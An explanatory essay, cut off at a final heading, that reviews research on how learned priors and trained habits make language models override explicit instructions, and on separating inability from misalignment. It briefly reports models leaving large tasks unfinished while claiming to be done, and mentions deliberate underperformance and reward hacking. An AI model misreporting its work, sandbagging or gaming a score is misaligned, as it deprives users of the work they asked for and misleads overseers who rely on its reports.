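A shift cipher moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet, wrapping around from "z" to "a". With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Moving each letter back 13 places recovers the message, whether it is a news headline or nonsense. Yet McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was improbable.

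The probable sentences came from a news service ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). The team made less probable versions by swapping in unexpected words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words to make the least probable versions ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The decoding procedure is the same for all three types of sentence.

### How a likely answer can beat the right one

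McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which in this case reads

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

The left side is the probability of an answer given the prompt, which a language model estimates when it writes. P(answer) is the learned prior, which here is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, ignoring the prompt. P(prompt | answer) is the likelihood, which measures how well the answer accounts for the prompt. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

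Only one message fits a given rot-13 text, so every other message should have a likelihood of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any prior. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. If a wrong answer keeps even a small likelihood, a high enough prior can make it more probable than the correct one.

For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" when the correct rot-13 decoding was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", which differ in one letter. Suppose the model reads this letter slightly unreliably, so that the likelihood is 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and that "changed" is 100 times as probable in this sentence. Multiplying likelihood by relative probability gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed". The wrong word gets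 84% of the total, so the model writes it every time under greedy decoding.

With these made-up numbers, the right word is the most probable only if the unreliability is below about 1%. If the message had said "changed", the same 5% unreliability would have done almost no harm, because the prior would have favoured the right answer.

To test for this error, McCoy and colleagues took probable sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely one, and encoded the results. When decoding them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. When a model can hardly decode the text at all, its output depends entirely on the prior. Given a sentence about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, a memorised phrase with a very high prior.

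### Predicting errors from the training problem

McCoy and colleagues call their method teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. They predict a system's behaviour from the problem the system developed to solve, which for a language model is predicting the next word of Internet text using a neural network. They compare the resulting errors to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. The method does not require the model itself to have the goal of predicting text.

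The team predicted that models would do better when the answer is probable text, when the task is common in the training data, and sometimes when the input is probable text. They expected the input's probability to matter least, because a model can often apply a procedure to text it has never seen, whereas any uncertainty about the answer makes the model somewhat more likely to produce probable text.

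The experiments tested Llama 3, Gemini 1.0, Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including sorting words, forming acronyms and multiplying numbers. Nearly all the tasks are very easy to specify. The table gives some of GPT-4's results, in per cent correct.

| What varied | Task | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Answer | Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
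| Answer | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21 | 11 |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42 | 23 |

The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect for every model on all five tasks used to test it, with two exceptions. Claude 3 showed no clear effect when forming acronyms, and Gemini 1.0 could not decode the cipher at all. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. It had a large effect when models had to give a public figure's date of birth, but that task requires outside knowledge.

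The frequency of a task also made a large difference. A shift of 12 is no harder to undo than a shift of 13, but the shift of 13, called rot-13, is over 100 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% for any other shift.

When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy depended more on how often the correct number appears in text than on how large it is. This supports the idea that the round numbers in models' wrong counts come from a learned prior that favors common numbers.

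McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. They therefore asked for answers directly in most tests, although they knew that writing out the steps can help a model. In a smaller test, writing out the steps made GPT-4 much better at the cipher but did not remove the effects of probability.

### Right letters, wrong word

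Models might be less accurate on improbable answers because a prior overrides a correct reading, or because they have had less practice with strange text and decode it less well. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated these possibilities by having GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time, writing down each letter before giving the whole word. If the letters are S, T, A and Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a strong prior might turn it into STAY.

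Every word had seven letters and two tokens, so differences in length or token count can't explain the results. Some were ordinary words such as "mariner", and others were nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The table shows how many of 100 words fell into each category.

| Shift and type of word | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
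| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

When GPT-4 decoded words letter by letter with a shift of 13, it got every letter right for 16 probable words and 16 improbable ones. But its final answers were right for 70 probable words and only 26 improbable ones. The difference therefore arose after the letter-by-letter decoding, when the model wrote out the whole word. With a shift of 4, it got every letter right for 21 improbable words but gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them.

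The prior also corrected mistakes. With a shift of 4, the model got at least one letter wrong in its steps but still reached the right answer for 34 probable words and one improbable word. Lack of practice with strange text does not readily explain why wrong letters so often led to the right word.

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 19 improbable words right even though the letters it had written out were wrong. A prior for real words can't explain this. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on so much rot-13 text that it can also decode it directly, without relying on those letters.

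### OpenAI's first reasoning model

OpenAI trained o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, which might have weakened the influence of next-word prediction. The original team repeated part of its study on the preview version. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 decoded 47% of the least probable rot-13 messages and 92% of the most probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38.

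OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden but disclosed how many tokens it used. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Token counts can reveal a difference in difficulty even when accuracy does not. For example, o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is the rarer task.

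Task frequency affected o1 much less than earlier models, partly because o1 made so few errors on the original tests. The effect returned on harder versions of the tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the message was probable, but did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 when the message was improbable.

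McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the prior could persist after training for reasoning. The model still generates text by predicting tokens, so probable text may have an advantage at every step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select one that leads to a plausible-looking answer.

### Has the effect lasted?

The effect persisted in several models released after GPT-4, but nobody appears to have repeated the original tests on the leading models of 2026, which may show a smaller effect or none.

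Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, come closest to a replication. They gave GPT-4o 25 English texts and 25 made of nonsense words, each encoded with a Caesar cipher at several shifts. With a shift of 3, it decoded all the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English texts and 32% of the nonsense.

When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table of letter substitutions before answering, every usable table was correct. With a shift of 3, it then encoded or decoded 80% of the English texts correctly but only 6% of the nonsense. With a shift of 9, it got 2% right for both kinds of text, so a bias toward English was not the only obstacle. The programs it wrote for the task always worked, whatever the text.

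Two reasoning models from that period had trouble when the correct answer was nonsense. QwQ-32B often questioned its decoded text because it contained no real words, and it reached its token limit without answering. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded the one nonsense message it received, but only after repeatedly writing that the result "does not make sense in English". This resembles the second explanation that McCoy and colleagues proposed for o1, that a model judges an answer partly by how plausible it looks.

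R1 also failed all five times to encode the words "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. Four of its answers had two neighbouring letters swapped, and the other had one wrong letter. None of these errors produced a real word, so they look more like slips in handling the letters than the result of a bias toward familiar text.

In *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), models had to work out a cipher from three examples and then decode a new message. They often wrote synonyms of the correct words, which suggests that they decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. When the team added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25% and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. Because the models also had to discover the cipher, this is a less direct test than decoding with a known shift.

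In a more recent study, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) directly measured models' priors over shifts, not over decoded text. They gave three small Gemma and Llama models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. All three showed consistent preferences, which must have come from the models because a random string gives no evidence for any shift. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 strongly favoured one small shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3.

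### Reading text from images

Models that transcribe text from images offer newer evidence of the same kind. A blurred or compressed image gives the model less information about what the text says (a weaker likelihood), while more language training can strengthen its expectations about which text is probable (a stronger prior). Bayes' rule predicts that in both cases the model will more often replace correct but improbable text with something more probable.

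*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested the effect of weaker visual evidence on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses images of pages into a small number of tokens. Disrupting the meaning of the sentences greatly reduced the model's accuracy when it had few image tokens. With many tokens, it read the text almost perfectly whether or not the sentences made sense.

*LinguDistill* (2026) strengthened the prior by training an image-reading model to recover the language skills of a text model. On 50 items that were not real words, errors rose from 4 to 11. For example, the new model read "PEAEC" as "peace". *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that most vision-language models changed a substantial share of deliberately altered words back to the originals, whereas traditional text-recognition software never did. These tasks also depend on how well a model reads images, so they can't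 show how often it would make such changes to text it receives as tokens.

### How this differs from a mechanism limit

Models succeed or fail at the same decoding procedure, on messages of similar length, depending on how probable the answer is. A network that could not carry out the procedure should fail on probable and improbable messages alike. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues gave it an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that a shift requires.

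A limit in the mechanism still contributes, because the prior can change the answer only if the decoding is unreliable. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25, where moving 25 letters back is the same as moving one forward. More steps along the alphabet evidently led to more errors, and the prior then influenced which errors were corrected and which reached the answer.

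More reliable decoding should therefore reduce the effect even if the prior stays the same. A harder task should bring the effect back, as happened when o1 had to sort words with the same first letter. Using a program to do the decoding largely avoids the problem.

A model might also change "chanted" to "changed" because it takes the odd word for a typing error and assumes the user wants a sensible message, which would be a mistake about the purpose of the task. One could test this by telling the model that the message may contain nonsense and that it must preserve every letter. If the errors disappeared, the model could evidently decode the message. But this would not prove that it had misunderstood the user, because the warning also makes nonsense a more probable answer.

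## Memorised phrases and trained habits against explicit instructions

When a model decodes a cipher, a learned prior can change the answer because the model may misread a letter. In other tasks, the prompt states the answer, so there is nothing to decode. In one, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy". Many models still gave a higher probability to "fonder", the proverb's usual ending.

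This prompt comes from Memo Trap, one of 11 winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. In another winning task, Resisting Correction, the prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, a few examples, and then a sentence with something odd in it, such as "prios" instead of "priors". Both tasks offer two possible continuations, and the model passes if it gives the requested one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers checked a sample of at least 50 examples from each task and agreed with every answer in the key.

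### Why larger models did worse

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell fairly steadily in nearly every model family as the computing power used in training increased. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model in the comparison. On Resisting Correction, small models usually repeated the odd word, and larger ones more often corrected it. The decline was steeper in two families trained to follow instructions or act as assistants.

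McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what a model learned in training and what it is told in the prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on their training. Results from a third task, Redefine, fit this explanation. The task redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π, and in every model family the largest model did worse than the smallest.

A small model may score better without being better at following instructions. If it has not memorised the proverb, it has little tendency to write "fonder", and a tendency to reuse words from the prompt may be enough to favour "heavy". Similarly, a model that has learned little about spelling has no strong tendency to correct "prios" instead of copying it. The larger models may have done worse because they had learned more phrases and spellings, even if they were no less able to use an instruction.

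### How the trend partly reversed

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell and then rose as the models grew.

"Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped" speculates that each task on which scores fall and then rise with model size contains an easier task that competes with it. In Memo Trap, the easier task is to complete the proverb. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models complete the proverb, and the largest can follow the instruction instead. However, the final rise on Memo Trap was slight, and the largest PaLM model still scored below chance.

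Adding one solved example to the prompt helped. On four tasks, PaLM's performance had still declined steadily as model size increased, and with the example these curves became U-shaped or flat. The largest model improved on all four, but on Memo Trap it still did not do substantially better than the smallest. A solved example shows the model that the tester wants the unusual answer, and it can also help establish whether a model can do the task at all.

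*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) later tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, on nine of the prize tasks with different amounts of reasoning. In most cases, accuracy stayed flat or rose as reasoning increased. More reasoning helped all three models on Resisting Correction and the two OpenAI models on Memo Trap. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate on Memo Trap when it used extended reasoning, but reasoning for even longer did not lower its accuracy further.

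Reasoning can also make a model more likely to apply a memorised solution to a question it doesn't fit. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. When the team asked for longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on such questions. The models often noted the resemblance to a known paradox and then tried to apply its solution. Accuracy tended to rise when the team added other mathematical puzzles to the prompt, especially for o3, apparently because the paradox was then harder to recognise.

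### Riddles with the trick removed

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, the question needs no trick answer, since Monday follows Sunday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs for *The Riddle Riddle*, each with a real riddle and a lookalike that has a literal answer. They asked nine models every question ten times, without reasoning mode, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation.

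The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the lookalikes. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to lookalikes, the model had looked for a trick or a hidden meaning.

The team also tested how well the models remembered the real riddles by giving them the first 40% of the words in each and asking them to continue word for word. The table shows, in per cent, how often each model's continuation was nearly exact and its accuracy on both kinds of question.

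| Model | Riddles recalled almost exactly | Real riddles correct | Lookalikes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

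The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the lookalike correctly. This is stronger evidence that memory causes the errors than the gap between the two average scores, because a general weakness at literal questions would not depend on how well the model knew the original riddle.

Memorising a riddle doesn't always make a model get its lookalikes wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, but Gemini got 86% of the lookalikes right and Claude only 35%. Something in how Google trained or set up Gemini evidently lets it recognise a riddle and still answer the question as written, but the study does not identify what.

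One hundred people, each given six of the questions, showed the opposite pattern. They got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the lookalikes right. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their reasoning to the problem more flexibly than models do. But the participants seem to have known few of the riddles. The team excluded eight of 600 answers because the person had seen the riddle before. Someone who doesn't know the riddle about the horse called Sunday can't be misled by remembering its answer. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles before giving them the lookalikes.

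### Famous puzzles made easy

Models that reason before answering can make the same kind of mistake. Malek and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the 97 original puzzles and 59.8% of the easy altered versions, such as the one about chameleons. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4% and 17.5%.

Four people read the solutions and looked for steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found such steps in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the easy versions. In 22 of these, o1 repeated the old solution almost unchanged and got the wrong answer. In six others it got the right answer despite the borrowed steps. On the chameleon puzzle, it correctly said that the chameleons could all become one colour, but its only reason was that the calculation that rules this out in the original puzzle no longer did. It did not mention the simpler reason, that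 the equal numbers of purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. This would count as a success if only final answers were scored.

When the team rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, o1's accuracy rose from 50% to 59% and GPT-4o's from 33% to 52%. Familiar wording can't account for all the errors, because o1 still failed on about four in ten of the rewritten puzzles. Not every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals, since o3 scored slightly higher on them in this smaller set, 75% against 73%.

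### Habits learned in post-training

A model can also have trouble with an instruction that conflicts with its trained habits, even when no memorised text is involved. Post-training teaches assistants to write tidy, correct and well-organised answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,012 requests that go against such conventions, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models marked the answers and agreed with human experts about 98% of the time. The table gives the English scores of o3 and Claude Opus 4, both with reasoning, rounded to whole numbers.

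| Type of request | What the model should do | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that no multiple-choice option is right | 57 | 30 |
| Deliberate flaws | Make a set number of typing errors | 88 | 84 |
| Code without comments | Leave out the usual explanations | 83 | 80 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68 | 47 |
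| Deliberately wrong answers | Get only five of ten easy questions right | 79 | 90 |
| Familiar problem, new question | Answer what the problem asks, without the usual calculation | 71 | 62 |
| Changed instructions | Follow only the last of several conflicting requests | 85 | 61 |
| Counterfactual answers | Answer from a passage that contains false statements | 82 | 85 |
| All types | | 76 | 67 |

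Models that do well on ordinary instructions can do badly on instructions that go against their training. One version of Qwen3 without reasoning came fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Its English score was 40, compared with 54 for the reasoning version of the same size. DeepSeek V3.1 scored zero on the English requests for deliberately wrong answers.

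Most of the failures don't seem to come from a lack of ability. When the team took the best of 32 attempts at each request, four of the five models it tested this way scored close to 90 or higher. A model is unlikely to write a program with no comments by luck.

Habits from post-training can affect a wider range of answers than text memorised in pretraining. A memorised proverb makes particular words more likely after a particular opening, whereas a habit of using lists can affect an answer on any subject. The web contains plenty of uncommented code and misspelled text, so a strong tendency to comment every line of code or correct every error more plausibly comes from post-training than from pretraining.

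*Inverse IFEval* does not separate the two sources cleanly. In one question, the model reads a passage in which H. G. Wells is named as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and has to answer who wrote the book according to the passage. A model that answers "Arthur Conan Doyle" is repeating a fact it could have learned in pretraining. In another question, two people run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the model has to give the distance each ran. A model that starts calculating with the speeds is probably following the method for a familiar type of problem, much as o1 did with the chameleons.

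Some failures are unrelated to convention. In one case, Claude Opus 4 had to make three typing errors in a sentence and made four. It made deliberate errors without difficulty but miscounted them.

Tracing an error to post-training requires testing the same model before and after that stage, which *Inverse IFEval* does not do. The nearest evidence is that performance on Resisting Correction declined more steeply in model families with additional training, which a habit of tidying up text would explain. But post-training can also make models less likely to give a familiar continuation. Another task in the contest asked models to continue A, B, A, B, A with an unexpected symbol. Nearly all the larger models failed every time. The exceptions were GPT-4, with and without further training, and a GPT-3 family that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers.

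When a model writes a list after the user has asked it not to, the list looks more like a fixed habit than an attempt to please. Post-training does reward answers that people approve of, but a model that pursued approval flexibly would follow the user's request and leave the list out.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

The text that overrides an instruction can come from earlier in the same prompt as well as from training. Many AI agents work by writing commands, known as tool calls, that other software carries out. If a call fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the prompt and lets the model try again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this makes small models more likely to repeat the failed call.

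The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tasks, such as finding a contact or writing a file. The failed tool calls contained mistakes such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call with the probabilities of the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the failed call's share of the total rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

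To find the cause, Gumaan also measured what happened when a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded.", replaced the error message. Let C be the text before the attempt, a the failed call, and π(a | C) the probability that the model writes a after C. The total change in log-probability then splits into two parts:

log π(a | C, a, error) − log π(a | C) = [log π(a | C, a, neutral) − log π(a | C)] + [log π(a | C, a, error) − log π(a | C, a, neutral)].

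The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in the text, and the second measures the effect of reporting that it failed. On average the total was 17.4, and the first bracket contributed 14.5 of it, or 83%. The second should have been negative, but it added 2.8. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. When three of the models had to repair short programs instead, the error messages made the faulty program slightly less likely, but having that program in the text had a far larger effect.

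An explicit instruction not to repeat a failed call had almost no effect on the call's log-probability, which changed by +0.07 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.21), a 7% rise in probability. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong lowered the log-probability by 13.2, making the same call more than 500,000 times less likely.

Induction heads copying the call could explain this, because the words "do not repeat" don't remove the call from the text. But Gumaan did not examine the attention heads, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

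Gumaan then let one of the models, with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks. With the usual record of failures, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. The instruction lowered this to 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 42% to 58%, so the model was not ignoring the instruction altogether. Deleting the failed call from the text raised repeats to 80%, because greedy decoding then produced the same call from the same text. When the software blocked calls that had already failed, repeats fell to 8%, but the model completed no more tasks.

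Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger models. Gumaan tested no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether the leading models have the same problem.

### What the user may have meant

Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses about what the user wanted. If someone asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, a listener may well suspect that they have misremembered the riddle, because otherwise it makes little sense to ask "How is this possible?" If nine in ten people who send this version have made a mistake, most of them want the answer about the horse.

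Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the models do not check whether the question needs a trick. That is a fair reply if the issue is how models reason. But the difference matters for questions about goals, because a model that wrongly guesses what the user wants may still be trying to do what the user wants.

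The riddle scoring partly answers the objection. It accepted unexpected answers that fit the words of the question, for instance that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. But it did not allow for a model that assumed the question contained a mistake. The prompt also required one definitive answer, which discouraged a model from saying that the question looked like a misquoted riddle.

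Moving a puzzle to a new setting also can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that accuracy will rise. When football fans replace the chameleons, the wording no longer cues a famous solution, and it no longer looks as if the user has misquoted a famous puzzle.

Resisting Correction is open to the same doubt. A person asked to repeat a sentence may correct an obvious typo out of courtesy, and the examples in the published prompt contain no errors, so they don't show how to handle one. The crowd workers' agreement shows that people can tell which answer the test expects, but the same people might prefer the corrected sentence if the original were their own. Question correction in *Inverse IFEval* is even less clear, because the prompt never tells the model to reject the options. Claude Opus 4 calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found that 75 was not among the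 choices, and picked 45 as a reasonable middle value, which was a bad answer but did not break an explicit instruction.

The surest way to rule out a misunderstanding is to state the unusual requirement in the prompt. Memo Trap prompts name the required last word, Redefine prompts give the new value of π, and the passage about Sherlock Holmes comes with an instruction not to correct any information. If a model still answers "fonder", 3 or "Conan Doyle", it is hard to explain the answer as a wrong guess about what the user meant.

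Even Memo Trap has a small flaw. A model could assign "fonder" a high probability as the start of a longer ending that satisfies the instruction, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a full stop after each option to prevent this. Letting the model write the whole sentence and checking the last word would also work.

After a model answers a riddle, researchers could ask whether it thinks the question contains a mistake. If it has answered that the horse is called Sunday and says there is no mistake, it is less likely to have charitably guessed that the question contained one. Asking before the answer might draw the model's attention to the changed word, and asking afterwards has the limitation that the model's account of its own answer could be wrong.

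Repeated failed tool calls are the hardest to explain by what the user wants. Retrying can make sense when a connection drops, but a call with a missing argument will fail every time, so nobody who wants the task done would want the agent to resend it unchanged.

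## Telling inability from unused ability

If a model ranks "fonder" above "heavy" although the prompt asks for "heavy", it may be unable to override the proverb, or it may have the ability but not use it. Only the second case could be evidence about its goals.

### The Codex criterion

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs, to try out a criterion for telling inability from unused ability. They call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell which of the two the user wants.

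A model is capable of a task, even if it usually fails at it, when researchers can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than it saw in pretraining, or altering its internals. The method must use an ability the model already has rather than add a new one. Researchers can also show capability indirectly, by finding that the model can do a second task that requires the first.

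Chen and colleagues gave Codex models 158 programming problems. Before each problem, the prompt contained three correctly solved examples, three examples with subtle bugs, or no examples. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment with instructions to write correct code despite any bugs in the earlier code helped only a little.

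The models could evidently write better code, so Chen and colleagues conclude that they were misaligned. However, the team assumed that the second condition held, reasoning that it could easily fine-tune a model to recognise the instruction. The bugs might also have confused the models too much for them to write good code. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, because Codex's training data contained many similar bugs.

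The criterion is easier to apply to tasks that are trivial to specify than to programming. A copied string is either right or wrong, but someone who wants working code usually also wants it to be short and readable, so a program with one fault might still be the best the model could do overall.

Stating the requirement in the prompt also makes the second condition easier to meet, but researchers still have to show that the model recognises the requirement, which they can do by asking it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left large tasks unfinished and claimed to be done. When asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they had not. This suggests that they could tell what the user wanted, but they may not have recognised that they were stopping early, because the question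 could have prompted their first check. Redwood Research also says it is unclear how far many of its examples reflect a problem of alignment or of capability.

### Why ability is hard to prove

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is therefore a problem of capability, alignment, or both. Showing that a system is misaligned requires proving that it could have done something it didn't do, which is usually very hard. If a customer service representative doesn't answer a question, the caller can't easily tell whether they don't know the answer or have orders not to give it.

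One clear success under different conditions can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failed attempts can fully rule it out, because another prompt might have worked or the model might have deliberately underperformed. Still, repeated failure makes inability more likely, especially if the same methods bring out abilities on similar tasks.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, users found that it was better at addition if the prompt began with a few solved sums. Some alignment researchers argued that the main obstacle to making such models useful would become getting them to use the abilities they already had. They expected more data and computing power to keep making models more capable, but saw no equally clear way to get a model to apply its abilities to the task a person had in mind. They accepted that lack of ability was still the bigger limit at the time.

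Post-training has since solved much of this problem, and assistants now follow most plain instructions without examples. The argument still fits some failures, such as those on unusual requests that models can meet if given many attempts. It fits counting less well. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised a model's counting capacity above its level with the plain question, although they tried only a few variations. In one test, adding up to 20,000 tokens of neutral text before the question changed none of the answers.

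### The simulator objection

Some critics of the criterion describe a language model as a simulator of text. A model trained only to predict text continues a prompt in a likely way. Buggy code is often followed by more buggy code, so Codex did what its training favoured. On this view, it is odd to call Codex misaligned, since it was never trying to solve the user's problem.

Chen and colleagues partly agree. They say it is unclear how far such a model has intentions, and they use quotation marks when they describe Codex as better understood as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful.

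Defenders reply that the criterion compares what a model writes with what it can write under other conditions, which makes sense even if the model has no intentions. People say a navigation app knows about traffic without supposing that it wants anything. The training objective explains why Codex wrote bugs, but the user still got worse code than the model could have produced. A game-playing program that exploits a flaw in its scoring rule also does what its training rewarded, and researchers commonly call that misalignment.

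This is a good defence, but it limits what the criterion can show. If a model can be misaligned without intentions, finding it misaligned does not show that it has a goal of its own. A model that answers "fonder" could meet every condition only because it predicts text. The objection is also weaker for today's assistants, because post-training rewards them for following instructions as well as for predicting text.

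### Skipping a letter of the alphabet

*Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents* describes a small case where a model may have an ability that plain prompting doesn't bring out. The task is to write the alphabet but leave out one letter. GPT-4 succeeded about half the time when the letter to leave out was the ninth. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, failed for all 24 letters tested, from B to Y.

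The post attributes the failure to a strong learned prior for the normal alphabet and tries to remove that prior. It explains the method with an example about money. Suppose 1,000 people each want to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five invest shrewdly and all succeed. The other 995 buy lottery tickets, and 45 of them succeed. If we ask a perfect predictor what a successful person probably did, it will say they bought lottery tickets, because 45 of the 50 winners did. To find out which action works best, we have to divide each action's share among the winners by its share among everyone:

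- Investing: 0.10 / 0.005 = 20
- Lottery tickets: 0.90 / 0.995 ≈ 0.9

By Bayes' rule, these results are proportional to each action's chance of success:

P(success | action) ∝ P(action | success) / P(action).

In the alphabet task, the instruction takes the place of success. The method runs GPT-2 on the letters so far, once with the instruction and once without, and subtracts the second set of scores from the first. The scores are logarithmic, so this amounts to dividing the probabilities. The method then picks the token whose score the instruction raises most. This rule alone tends to pick nonsense, so the method considers only the five tokens that GPT-2 scores highest without the instruction.

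This gave the right letter in 8 of 24 cases. With solved examples in the prompt instead, GPT-2 gave only one or two right answers, which it copied from the examples.

Eight out of 24 is weak evidence. If the right letter were always among the five candidates, choosing at random would give about five right answers on average, and eight or more about 9% of the time. It is more convincing that in 18 of 24 cases, the instruction to skip a letter raised the score of the following letter more than the score of the letter to be skipped. This happened in 21 cases when the prompt did not mention the alphabet.

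Even this might not mean that GPT-2 used the instruction, because any text that makes the normal alphabet less certain could reduce the expected letter's lead over the others. A better test would check that the effect appears only at the letter named in the instruction.

### What each intervention can show

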